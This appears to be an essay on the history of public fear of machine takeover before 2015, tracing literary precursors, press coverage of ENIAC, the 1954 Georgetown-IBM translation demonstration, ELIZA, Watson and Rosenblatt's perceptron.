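# Public fear of machines taking over, from early AI research to popular culture, before 2015

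## The fear of a machine takeover and the computers it attached to

A machine takeover is an imagined event in which machines gain control over human affairs and people cannot take it back. Novelists and playwrights described such events before anyone had built an electronic computer. The public first learned of electronic computers in the 1940s. In the 1950s, researchers in the new field of artificial intelligence (AI) began to show programs that translated Russian, told simple patterns apart and, a little later, held short conversations. Newspapers reported on these machines to readers who already knew the older stories. By the end of 2014, takeover was a common film plot, and a few researchers were working on how to prevent one. It is hard to say how much the machines, the newspapers and the films each added to the fear, partly because people have used the same words for several different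 worries.

### What counts as a takeover

In October 1964 the American business magazine Fortune ran a long article on computers that could learn and solve problems. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) sorted the public's fears into three. Columnists worried about unemployment so high that the government would have to intervene on a massive scale. Other people feared that computers would become so intelligent, and even creative, that most of humanity would sink to a "humiliating and intolerably inferior role". The third fear was that people would let computers make their important decisions, including moral ones, because a machine's answers look so neat.

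None of these outcomes is quite a takeover. Mass unemployment leaves governments in charge, and in Burck's version they would govern more than before. People who let a computer decide can usually stop, and Burck expected competition to punish any company that didn't stop. Inferiority comes closest, since machines that outclass people at everything might well end up in control, but a person can lose every game of chess and still run his own life.

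Burck reported a warning in the journal Science by David L. Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, that military computers would react too fast for the officers nominally in command to make any judgment. Officers who have no time to reverse a computer's decision are close to losing control of it.

The word "Frankenstein" in an old source is poor evidence that anyone feared a machine takeover. In a 1984 panel discussion, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the science journalist M. Mitchell Waldrop described the anxieties he had just met among members of the public at a seminar on AI. He used "Frankenstein Anxiety" to mean the fear of losing one's job. The other anxieties he described concerned surveillance and life as a cog in a faceless system, and nobody in his account expected computers to seize power.

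Takeover stories also differ in why the machine does harm. In some it is indifferent and harms people as a side effect of pursuing another goal, while in others it is malicious and harms them because it hates them or wants to rule them. Burck opens with an example of each, without noting the difference: the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted servant nearly drowned his world, and Frankenstein's monster, who destroyed his maker.

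An engineer can answer the fear of a hateful computer by pointing out that computers have no feelings, but this does not answer the fear of an indifferent one. For the psychologist Ulric Neisser, whom Burck quoted at length, the lack of feeling was itself the problem. Neisser saw no more reason to fear machines that thought as people do than to fear people. But he considered actual computers "shallowly motivated", meaning that they worked only on the problem in front of them and took no account of anything else a human decision-maker would weigh. His description closely fits the indifferent machine, although he was thinking of people who misuse computers for social or military decisions and did not predict a takeover.

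### Stories older than computers

In the best-known legend of the golem, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague shapes a man out of clay and brings it to life to protect the city's Jews. In many versions it runs wild and he has to turn it back into clay. Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797) is a clearer example of indifference. The apprentice enchants a broom to carry water, but he cannot remember the word that stops it. He chops it in two, and both halves go on carrying water. Walt Disney filmed the story in *Fantasia* (1940) with Mickey Mouse as the apprentice, so a newspaper reader in 1946 may well have seen it.

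Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is the usual model for a malicious creation, although the creature turns on his maker only after being abandoned. His victims are Frankenstein's family and friends, but Frankenstein also fears a wider threat. He destroys the creature's half-built mate because he imagines the pair breeding a race that would threaten humanity.

In 1863 Samuel Butler wrote to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, to suggest that machines were evolving much as Darwin had shown that animals do, and that people would end up serving them. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has destroyed its machines on the advice of a scholar who foresaw this. The scholar's argument starts from machine consciousness, though the American public broadcaster KQED holds that Butler barely touched on the subject. KQED does credit him with the idea that people would come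 to depend on machines. Butler's machines gain control without malice, because people can no longer live without them and so look after them.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. His robots are artificial people made of something like flesh. A factory sells them as workers, and governments arm them as soldiers. Eventually they rise up and kill every human being but one. The American writer Isaac Asimov had tired of that plot by 1942, when he set out his Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless an order would break that rule, and it must protect itself unless doing so would conflict with either duty. Asimov then wrote many stories about how the laws go wrong.

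All of this came before the public had heard of an electronic computer, so computers cannot have started the fear. But they could give it, in Burck's words, "a reality and immediacy no other invention ever has".

### ENIAC and the "electronic brain"

ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, introduced most Americans to electronic computing. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built it for the US Army. The War Department (1946) announced it that February, describing a 30-ton machine with about 18,000 vacuum tubes in a room of 30 by 50 feet. It could do an addition in 1/5000 of a second. The army wanted it to calculate the firing tables that gunners needed to aim, work that had kept about 200 trained "computers" busy, as people who did calculations were still called.

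A companion release, the War Department's *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946), explained how the machine was set up to solve a problem. A scientist first wrote the problem as equations and broke these down into single arithmetic steps. Someone then set switches and made connections so that the machine's units would carry out the steps in order. ENIAC came closest to making a decision in "magnitude discrimination," in which it compared two numbers and followed one of two courses depending on the result.

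In *ENIAC*, Martin (1995) reconstructed the machine's launch and its press coverage. The mathematician Arthur Burks told reporters that he would add 5,000 numbers and pushed a button, and the sum was finished before they had looked up. ENIAC then calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds, ten seconds less than the shell's flight would take. Headline writers called it a "magic brain", "super-brain", "robot brain" and "mechanical Einstein". Several papers reported that the machine had done 100 years of mathematics in two hours, but the War Department had said that the job, equal to 100 years of one person's work, took two weeks, including two hours of electronic computing.

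Some of this vocabulary came from the War Department, which called ENIAC a "mathematical robot" in a release where it also stressed that the machine could not do creative thinking. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors, gave reporters a similar caution, and later that year he told a schoolchild that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic". Some journalists repeated this caution. Time called ENIAC the latest "mechanical brain" but assured readers that it did nothing mysterious.

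Martin argues that the headlines shaped public attitudes for decades, raising hopes and even fear. She used content analysis, which sorts and counts the content of texts under fixed rules, to study 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from the papers of a later lawsuit. She looked mainly at the headlines and assumed that the collection was typical. The headlines she reproduces express excitement, and hardly any express fear. One New York paper joked that ENIAC would not mind the baby yet. The Los Alamos Times called it a "mathematical Frankenstein", but as a compliment to its speed and accuracy. Her evidence for the effect on readers comes from surveys from 1963 onwards, which cannot show whether people got their ideas from the headlines of 1946.

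Lord Mountbatten, an admiral and radio specialist, helped spread the phrase "electronic brain" in Britain that autumn. He told a dinner of radio engineers that new machines would exercise "choice and judgment" and might even play chess, according to *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946) in The Press, the Christchurch newspaper that had printed Butler's letter 83 years earlier. The physicist Douglas Hartree, who had used ENIAC, protested in a letter to the Times on 7 November. He wrote that such machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do", in a passage that *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) reprints.

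He lost that argument. Edmund Berkeley, an early American populariser of computers, called his 1949 book *Giant Brains*. In a passage reproduced on Infostory's *This Day In Information* (2011), Berkeley describes ENIAC as a "he" who earned his living "by electronic thinking". In the preface to *Faster Than Thought* (1953), a British book on computing, Bowden assumed that most people had heard of "Electronic Brains".

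The name "electronic brain" is a frame, a choice of words, comparisons and pictures that a reporter uses to tell an audience what an event means. It compares the machine to a person and leads people to ask which is better, which directly feeds the fear of inferiority. A story about a malicious takeover also has to suggest that the machine wants something, and the name doesn't do that.

### The founding of AI, and its winters

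AI got its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wrote for a summer workshop. On 31 August 1955 they proposed that ten men spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They conjectured that researchers could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought one summer might bring a significant advance on at least one of these.

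Historians usually date the field from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, but John McCarthy, who led the proposal for it, began his account in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) with religion because "thoughts about machines thinking were old". The new name, "artificial intelligence", had the same drawback as "electronic brain". According to Burck, many researchers shuddered at it because it aroused "irrelevant emotional responses".

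The demonstrations and programs that matter most for the fear, up to 2014, are these:

- 1954: IBM and Georgetown University show a computer translating Russian sentences into English.
- 1958: The US Navy presents the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's device for learning to tell patterns apart.
- 1959: Arthur Samuel of IBM publishes his work on a program that learns to play checkers.
- 1966: Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT describes ELIZA, a program that imitates a psychotherapist in typed conversation.
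- 1971: Terry Winograd, also at MIT, completes SHRDLU, which answers typed questions about a simulated table of blocks.
- 1997: IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.
- 2011: IBM's Watson wins the television quiz *Jeopardy!*
- 2012: A neural network from the University of Toronto wins the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
- 2014: In a London contest, a third of the judges take a chatbot named Eugene Goostman for a 13-year-old boy.

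Progress between these dates was uneven. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after researchers fail to deliver what they promised. Drew McDermott of Yale mentioned the phrase at the 1984 panel, along with a joke about nuclear winter. In the worst case he described, startups would fail, big companies would lose interest, and everybody would hurriedly rename their research projects.

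Many accounts describe two AI winters. *A brief history of AI* (2021) traces the first to two official reports, one by the ALPAC committee on machine translation in the United States (1966) and one by James Lighthill on AI in Britain (1973). The historian Thomas Haigh disputes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. American funding for machine translation did dry up after the ALPAC report, but membership of the leading computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Haigh suspects that any slowdown hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs of the period.

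He has no such doubts about the slump that began in the late 1980s. Companies had bought expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, and found that they had to hire new experts to maintain them. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, he shows that by 2010 printed references to AI were less than a third as frequent as at their peak. This long slump can help show whether research news or films kept the fear of a machine takeover alive, because a fear that depended on research news should have faded in those years.

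### The claim in three links

A simple account of this history has three steps, any of which could be wrong even if the others are right. First, researchers showed impressive machines, and journalists turned them into alarming news. Second, the news, together with films, made the public afraid of a takeover. Third, when a few people at small institutes and universities took up AI safety research, which is work on keeping advanced AI from causing serious harm, they built on the images already in circulation.

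Testing whether research led to alarming coverage requires comparing press reports of a demonstration with what the researchers said about it. ENIAC shows why both are needed, since the army supplied the word "robot" as well as the disclaimer. Individual reports can also mislead because people remember the lurid ones. Counting coverage over many years guards against this.

The claim that press coverage and films made the public afraid is the one that writers most often take for granted. KQED states that HAL, the murderous computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "made an impression on the public where scientists had not", but cites no survey. The 1984 panel had no better evidence. Waldrop judged from one seminar that the public's fears were as strong as its inflated hopes, while Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". Polls can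 show what people believed, but they seldom show where the belief came from. An experiment that shows a film to some people and not to others can isolate a cause, but only over hours or weeks, whereas the claim covers decades.

The evidence for how these stories influenced AI safety research is in the researchers' own texts, which show what stories they mention and whether they use them as models or as mistakes to correct. It matters a good deal whether they cite Frankenstein's monster or the enchanted broom of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". Even a fond citation is limited evidence, since an author may have worked out the argument first and then looked for a story that readers would know.

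## Press reports of machines that translated and conversed

On 7 January 1954, at its New York headquarters, IBM showed reporters, scientists and government officials a computer program that translated Russian into English, which it had prepared with Georgetown University. An operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and a printer typed each one in English within about ten seconds. The New York Times reported the demonstration on its front page the next morning. Most readers had never heard of machine translation and knew computers only as machines for arithmetic. The coverage of this demonstration is a good place to check whether news of AI research spread the fear of a machine takeover.

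### How the translator worked

Leon Dostert, who had organised the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, ran Georgetown's language institute and wanted a small experiment to show what was possible. His colleague Paul Garvin worked out the language rules, and Peter Sheridan, an IBM mathematician, programmed them. The historian John Hutchins, who later reconstructed the system from their papers, reports in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the dictionary had 250 entries, some whole Russian words and others only stems or endings. Each entry offered one or two English equivalents and carried up to three codes. The first code selected one of six rules, and the other two were marks that rules selected by neighbouring entries checked for.

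One rule copied the English equivalent into the translation. Another swapped two words, so that the Russian *gyeneral mayor* came out as "major general". Two more selected one of two English equivalents based on the entry after or before. Another turned word endings into English prepositions or dropped them. The remaining rule also made a choice, often whether to include "the", which Russian lacks.

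Reporters liked the sentence *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*. Its first word had only one English equivalent, "magnitude", which the program copied. The next word, *ugla*, was harder because the stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle". The program split the word into *ugl-* and *-a*. Code 121 on the stem triggered a rule that checked the next entry for 221, which selected the first equivalent, or 222, which selected the second. The ending *-a* carried 222, so the program chose "angle". The ending also carried code 131, which triggered a rule that looked back for the mark 23. That mark was missing, so the program put "of" before the noun.

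The program translated the whole verb as "is determined". The next stem could be "relation" or "the relation", and a mark on the following word selected "the relation". The program translated the stem's ending as "by" and moved it to the front. In the same way, it used the endings of the words for length and arc to put "of" before each. The preposition *k* could be "to" or "for", and a mark on *radyius-* selected "to". The last ending, *-u*, would have added a second "to", but this time the program found the mark 23, on *k*, and left the ending out. The printer typed, "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

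A person could do all this with a set of cards. According to *701 Translator* (1954), IBM's press release for the event, officials in Washington who knew no Russian had followed the same instructions by hand and produced correct translations.

The designers had chosen sentences to suit the rules: all were statements, and none contained a "not". Hutchins thinks the system could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same pattern, such as "Gasoline is obtained out of crude oil", but its designers had fitted the codes to the general sentences one at a time. One Russian verb came out as "appears" when Vladimir appeared for work and as "constitutes" when penal law constituted a section of legislation. The program selected the translation using a mark on the preceding noun, even in a sentence where that noun was not the verb's subject. Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery". Reporters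 mostly quoted the general sentences, since their readers could judge those more easily than statements about saltpetre. The Georgetown group dropped the coding method after a few months' study.

### What the newspapers made of it

IBM used the word "brain" in the first sentence of its press release, but explained further down that the "brain" "cannot think independently" and only follows instructions that people have prepared. The Jamestown Post-Journal, a local paper in New York State, reprinted the release almost word for word as *Electronic Brain Translates From Russian to English* (1954). Other papers were more careful. Robert Plumb's front-page report for the New York Times, which Hutchins (1994) reproduces in full in *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954*, uses "device" and "calculator" instead of "brain". The Times of London, in *Language Machine Demonstration* (1954),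 wrote of machines "popularly known as" electronic brains. Chemical and Engineering News, the chemists' trade magazine, repeated both parts of IBM's message in *Electronic Brain Translates Russian* (1954), writing that the brain performs "feats of genius" but "just can't think for itself".

Reporters who compared the machine to a person were usually joking. In *It's all done by machine*, Ubell (1954) wrote in the New York Herald Tribune that it had gone quiet for a moment "as if thinking", and he called the random errors that shut it down twice "nervous breakdowns". He also relayed the engineers' assurance that no pint-sized Russian sat inside pulling the levers. In *Robot translates nimbly*, Kenny (1954) of the Christian Science Monitor described the "brain" as having a "nonchalant attitude". For *'Robot Brain' Translates Russian into King's English*, Gabbett (1954) rang Dostert's wife,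 who said it was all Greek to her. An IBM publicity man supplied the pun for Chemical Week's *Polyglot Brainchild* (1954). Newsweek's *The Bilingual Machine* (1954) called the computer a "disappointingly slow worker" because it had to sort through a stack of punched cards first.

Some of the admiration was extravagant. *Electronic Linguistics*, a 1954 editorial in the New York Herald Tribune, compared a perfected translating machine to Gutenberg's movable type and noted how far the airplane had come in fifty years. An editorial in Kenny's paper welcomed anything that might ease understanding between English and Russian speakers. It also assured readers that the world would still need linguists, which suggests the writer expected some worry about jobs. Public fear in 1954 centered on the Soviet Union, which also helped the machine's reception, because IBM was offering a machine that could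 read Soviet journals.

*Georgetown-IBM experiment*, an archive's list of the coverage, has twenty newspaper and magazine items. Sixteen are from general newspapers, Newsweek and the two chemistry magazines, and only one of these expresses fear of the machine. The other fifteen mention almost no danger except electrocution. According to the Globe and Mail's *Electronic Translations Possible in Five Years* (1954), Sheridan told the United Press that 300 amperes ran through the computer and that two were enough to kill a man. The archive serves people interested in machine translation and leans towards serious papers and trade magazines, so it may well have missed fearful coverage in the tabloids.

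The frightened reporter was Noel Barber of the London Daily Mail, who spent two days with the computer almost a month after the demonstration. Barber (1954), in *Noel Barber meets the Brain*, calls the computer "frightening and almost diabolical" and flies to Bermuda thinking of the "terrifying powers" that man is unleashing into machines. He doesn't describe machines taking over, though his language would suit such a story. His "Frankenstein monsters" are machines that "obey the every whim of man". He is troubled that they think and work faster than people can, which is closer to the fear of inferiority, but he also calls their value to humanity limitless.

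He also dramatized his account. He says that he racked his brains for a few words remembered from a stay in Russia and submitted them for translation. The sentence he gives, *Mi pyeryedayem mislyi posryedstvom ryechyi*, "We transmit thoughts by means of speech", is the first example in IBM's press release, spelled identically. The machine had 250 dictionary entries and could hardly have translated a sentence that he had really made up.

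Where the reports went wrong, it was in promising too much. Dostert's forecast in the press release was fairly guarded. He said that in "five, perhaps three years" electronic translation might be a fact in "important functional areas of several languages", and that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. Journalists, helped by the researchers, attached the same few years to quite different things:

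- In the New York Times, IBM would have a special translating machine ready in three to five years.
- In the Herald Tribune, three to five years was the wait for machines that could read printed text.
- In the Globe and Mail, a brain able to translate a whole Russian book "at a glance" might arrive within five years.
- The Financial Times' *The Electronic Translator* (1954) reported hopes of a multilingual translator for business people and scientists by 1958.

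Ubell went further, writing that the machine would eventually be able to translate "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework". No other newspaper printed this example, and Hutchins suspects that Ubell made it up. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic brain may be near as translator* (1954) had a slightly more cautious headline, but it also predicted that improved versions would cover the dictionaries of every language.

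Some of the terror was added later. On the demonstration's 61st anniversary, the Paris Review's *Amazing Robot Brain Translates Russian* (2015) described the computer as "massive, terrifying", then said that people had been pleased. The second remark fits the 1954 reports much better than the first.

### The ALPAC report

The demonstration attracted funding from American agencies. The Central Intelligence Agency paid for a full-scale project at Georgetown, starting with about $400,000 over three years, and other agencies supported groups elsewhere. In 1964 the agencies set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess the results. ALPAC (1966) concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that none was "in immediate prospect".

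The committee cited a test in which people read Russian papers in different English versions. In physics, readers of raw machine output were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Samples from four systems that had translated the same article about space biology showed why. One printed "onion/bow" because the Russian word means both. Another, descended from the Georgetown project, translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and a third rendered cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics".

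ALPAC printed eleven of the 1954 sentences beside these samples. The older sentences were easier to read, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers the comparison a serious flaw, because the 1954 system could handle only the kind of sentence its designers had built it for. Newspapers in 1954 had also read too much into a few selected sentences, taking them as a sample of what computers would soon do with any text.

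The loss of American funding after ALPAC is well known. Hutchins adds that the public and other scientists came to believe machine translation was hopeless, and that for years interest in it was "almost shameful". He also thinks people exaggerate the report's effect. Georgetown had received no money since 1963, and the University of Texas kept its project going until 1975. Titus (1967) wrote that the report had brought so much bad publicity that the field's future was uncertain.

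In Science, Nelson (1967) treated the report as a sporting result in which "plain untransistorized man" had scored a victory over the computer. He ended by assuring translators that they were in little danger of losing their jobs to technology. Georgetown's director told him that usable machine translation was four to five years away, much as Dostert had said thirteen years earlier. In Nelson's joke man beats the electronic brain, a reversal of the usual result, but the contest is still about who is cleverer and who keeps the job. Hardly anyone had presented translating machines as dangerous, so their failure was not news that a danger had passed.

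### ELIZA and its maker

Joseph Weizenbaum published his conversation program, ELIZA, in 1966, the year of the ALPAC report. He named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a duchess. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist using Carl Rogers's method, which consists mostly of turning patients' statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can appear to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes the question has a purpose.

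ELIZA, as Weizenbaum (1966) describes it, looks for a keyword in what the user typed. The keyword leads to a template, or "decomposition rule," that cuts the sentence into parts. A reassembly rule then builds a reply from some of the parts.

In the published conversation, the user types "my boyfriend made me come here". ELIZA finds the keyword "my", changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", and applies a template that means "anything, then *your*, then anything". The text after "your" is "boyfriend made you come here". One of the reassembly rules puts "your" in front of this text to produce the reply "Your boyfriend made you come here".

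ELIZA also stores the sentence for later. At the end of the conversation, the user types only "Bullies". The word contains no keyword and ELIZA has no other rule to use, so it uses the stored phrase to ask whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The reply, reprinted in Lapham's Quarterly's *Talking Cure*, reads like the remark of a therapist who has been listening and has made a connection.

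The published conversation is more credible than the 1954 translations. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that when researchers ran Weizenbaum's original code again after about sixty years, it reproduced the conversation except in two places.

Weizenbaum expected a program to lose its magic once people saw how it worked. He wanted his explanation to do this for ELIZA, and wrote that few programs needed it more. He also reported that some people had been "very hard to convince" that it was not human. David Parnas, a computer scientist who heard him speak, recalls in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that others knew it was a machine and still wanted to consult it. The press enjoyed ELIZA too. The Harvard Review had already run "Conversations with a Mechanical Psychiatrist" in 1965, and the Boston Globe sent a reporter to sit at the typewriter and printed part of the result. Calling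 the program a psychiatrist presented it as a helper, though it knew no medicine, as "translator" had done for the IBM 701.

Many researchers never used Weizenbaum's own version of ELIZA. Bernie Cosell wrote a copy in Lisp, then the main programming language of AI, and it spread through universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) calls it ironic that Weizenbaum had set out to study how people come to credit a machine with intelligence, but his program became a famous example of AI.

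The most repeated story about ELIZA concerns Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, yet asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he first told the story, in 1967, he offered it as evidence of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. By 1976 he had changed his mind about what the incident meant and told it as a warning. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes a passage in which he was "startled" by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the computer.

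Two other reactions contributed to the change, according to *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a lecture slide from the University of St Andrews. Some therapists proposed using such programs on patients, and some people believed that ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding language. The therapists' proposal was probably more serious for Weizenbaum, since they knew what a patient needs and were ready to leave the work to a program that understood nothing.

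In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that AI might be possible but that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. His objection is close to one of the fears Burck had reported in *Fortune* twelve years earlier, that people would hand their moral decisions to machines.

Weizenbaum worried about machines' obedience rather than their revolt. He wrote that no playwright or emperor had ever had as absolute an authority as a programmer has over a program (Weizenbaum, 1975). He recalled Lord Acton's remark that power corrupts, and thought it had corrupted programmers. In the book he came nearer to the idea of takeover in a chapter on programs too large for anyone to understand. He argued that institutions had come to depend on such systems and could neither check their decisions nor do without them.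 People would then have lost control, much as in Butler's *Erewhon*, though no machine had wanted it. But Weizenbaum blamed the people who had given up their judgement, and he thought they could refuse to give it up.

### From SHRDLU to Watson

Unlike ELIZA, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU had a model of the things under discussion. A user could type an order to put a block in a box, and a simulated arm on a screen would move it. The user could then ask why the program had moved some other block first, and get a sensible answer. SHRDLU kept a record of where every block was and of the goal behind each move, so it could work out what the word "it" referred to. But the program dealt only with simulated coloured blocks on a table, which gave reporters little to fear, and it became famous mainly among researchers.

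In February 2011, American television viewers saw a far more capable question-answering machine. IBM had built Watson, named after Thomas J. Watson, the company's chairman at the time of the 1954 demonstration, to play *Jeopardy!*, a quiz in which contestants get a clue and must respond with a question. The program searched a large store of documents for possible answers, scored each one against many kinds of evidence, and pressed the buzzer only if the best answer scored high enough. Although it wrongly answered "Toronto" to a clue about American cities, it beat the show's two most successful players, finishing with $77,147 to Ken Jennings's $24,000 and Brad Rutter's $21,600.

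Jennings knew before the last clue that he could not catch up. Under his answer he wrote that he, for one, welcomed "our new computer overlords". He had adapted the line from a 1994 episode of *The Simpsons*, in which a television newsreader wrongly believes that giant ants are about to conquer the Earth and quickly offers them his services. Newspapers around the world repeated the joke. The New York Times included it in the opening of its report, which said that the human players "surrendered meekly".

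Jennings's joke, made at a journalist's expense, is the first mention of a takeover in the coverage of language machines described here. It relied on millions of viewers recognising the idea of machines ruling people and feeling safe to laugh at it. In a more serious essay for the online magazine Slate, Jennings wrote about work, as the Monitor's editorial writer had in 1954. He compared himself to a factory worker whose job had gone to a robot and guessed that quiz contestants would not be the last to be replaced.

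Viewers may have laughed because the idea seemed absurd or because it made them uneasy, and the newspaper reports don't show which. Journalists mostly presented machines that used language as wondrous or comic, but it is harder to establish what readers felt. Hutchins writes that the 1954 demonstration impressed the general public, which is plausible, but he cites no poll. One reader, Pei (1954), wrote to the Herald Tribune that January. In *A Word on Languages*, he objected to the "paeans of praise" for a gadget that could translate half a dozen words at a time, and asked how far Americans would go to save themselves the trouble of learning a language. He did not complain that the machines were dangerous.

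## Press reports of machines that recognised images

In July 1958, four years after IBM showed its translator, at least two American newspapers compared a new invention, the perceptron, to Frankenstein's monster. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, had designed it to learn to tell shapes apart, and the US Navy was paying for it. This was early work on pattern recognition, in which machines sort images, sounds or other inputs into classes. In 1970, a robot with a camera prompted Life magazine to publish a full account of how machines could take over, which no reporter had done for the translator.

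### How a perceptron learns

Rosenblatt modelled his planned machine on the eye and the brain. An image fell on a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors. Each sensor sent signals to some of the "association units" behind the grid, through connections he meant to wire largely at random. Some connections excited a unit and others inhibited it. A unit that received enough excitation sent its own signal to a response unit, which gave the machine's answer by switching on or off, for example on for a square and off for a circle.

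Each association unit had a number, now called a weight, that set how much its signal added to the total reaching the response unit, and the machine learned by changing these numbers. In the best-known version of the learning rule, the weights change only after a wrong answer. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) write this rule as a few lines of code in *perceptron*, a book that is part poetry and part history. The program adds up the weights of the active inputs, plus one extra weight that always counts. It answers 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If it wrongly answers 0, it raises the extra weight and the weight of every active input by a fixed amount, and if it wrongly answers 1, it lowers them.

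A toy version needs only four sensors in a row, A and B on the left and C and D on the right, each connected directly to the output. The output should be 1 when a mark is on the right and 0 when it is on the left. All the weights start at zero, and each correction changes a weight by 1.

| Card | Active sensors | Total | Answer | Weights afterwards (A, B, C, D, extra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on the right | C, D | 0 | 0, wrong | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
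| Mark on the left | A, B | 1 | 1, wrong | −1, −1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Mark on the right | C, D | 2 | 1, correct | no change |
| Mark on the left | A, B | −2 | 0, correct | no change |

Two mistakes are enough, and the toy will now also give the correct answer for a new card with a smaller mark that covers only sensor C. If some set of weights gets every example right, the rule always reaches one after a finite number of corrections; otherwise, the weights never stop changing.

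In the summer of 1958, Rosenblatt was still describing a slightly different procedure in his laboratory's magazine, in which each association unit gained strength whenever it was active (Rosenblatt, 1958). To train the machine, an experimenter showed it a square and forced the correct answer. Feedback from the answer made the units on that answer's side more active, so they gained strength faster than the others. Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 units on each side, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly identify a figure it had seen before 92 percent of the time and a new one 85 percent of the time.

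Without an experimenter, this machine was useless because it drifted towards giving the same answer to everything. But Rosenblatt had recently worked out that if the units' strengths also decayed over time, a perceptron should sort its inputs into classes of similar things without anyone specifying the classes. He had a proof and hoped to have a working model within a year.

### July 1958

On 7 July, before the model was ready, the navy showed reporters a simulated perceptron at the US Weather Bureau in Suitland, Maryland. The simulation ran on an IBM 704, a two-million-dollar general-purpose computer. The operators fed it punched cards, some with squares on the left and some on the right. At first its answers showed no pattern. The New York Times reported that after about 50 trials it could tell the two kinds of card apart. The Christian Science Monitor put the number at 30 or 40 and reported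 that the program was then consistent 97 percent of the time over 100 trials.

The program was interesting because it had learned to tell left from right by changing its own weights, without being given instructions that any programmer could have written in a few minutes. The navy and Rosenblatt helped reporters explain why this mattered by making predictions. According to the Times, later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names, and instantly translate speech in one language into speech or writing in another. Rosenblatt told reporters that in principle it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence.

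His own article is equally bold in places. He begins with the machines of science fiction and writes that "we are now about to witness the birth of such a machine". He thought that perceptrons might one day read handwriting, summarise scientific papers, land aircraft, and travel into space as robot passengers and describe what they found. He also wrote that such speculation could not really be evaluated yet and that the parts would have to become far cheaper. He cautioned against expecting practical applications soon and said the next stage might take two years or ten.

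The Monitor's reporter, Herbert Nichols, called the perceptron the first non-biological system thought able to identify things "without any human training or control". The phrase came from the perceptron's inventor, Rosenblatt, who used it twice in his article that summer. He meant it, because he was thinking of the perceptron with decaying strengths. Dobson and Mosteirin instead treat it as the mistake of a reporter who had heard a simplified story. Nichols should have made clear that this machine was still mostly a theorem, but any reader who was unsettled by the idea of a machine beyond human control was reacting to Rosenblatt's own words.

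### Frankenstein in the headlines

The Times ran its report on page 25 under the headline "New Navy Device Learns by Doing", with a subheading that described the computer as "Designed to Read and Grow Wiser". Apart from the startling remark about consciousness, the language resembles that of a school report. Five days later the paper covered the subject again under the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", which is cited in a Smithsonian magazine article on early machine learning.

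The Daily Boston Globe ran a more excitable report, headlined "Navy's Going to Build Robot That Can Think", which greeted the news with "Shades of Frankenstein!" It also told readers that such devices might be important to the defence of the Western world. Dobson and Mosteirin turned the report into a poem by deleting most of it. The poem still mentions missiles, bombers, Mozart, a beagle and a collie, which were examples of what the machine might learn to tell apart. The Globe seems to have used Frankenstein to say that a scientist was making something lifelike, before turning to its uses.

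Rosenblatt remembered a worse headline, from a newspaper in Tulsa, Oklahoma: "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". This was probably a headline and a subheading run together, not a claim that the robot had designed the monster. He quotes only these words, so it is unclear whether the article's tone was fearful or amused. But a monster is more menacing than a brain, and a reader who only glanced at the page would have thought the navy was making one.

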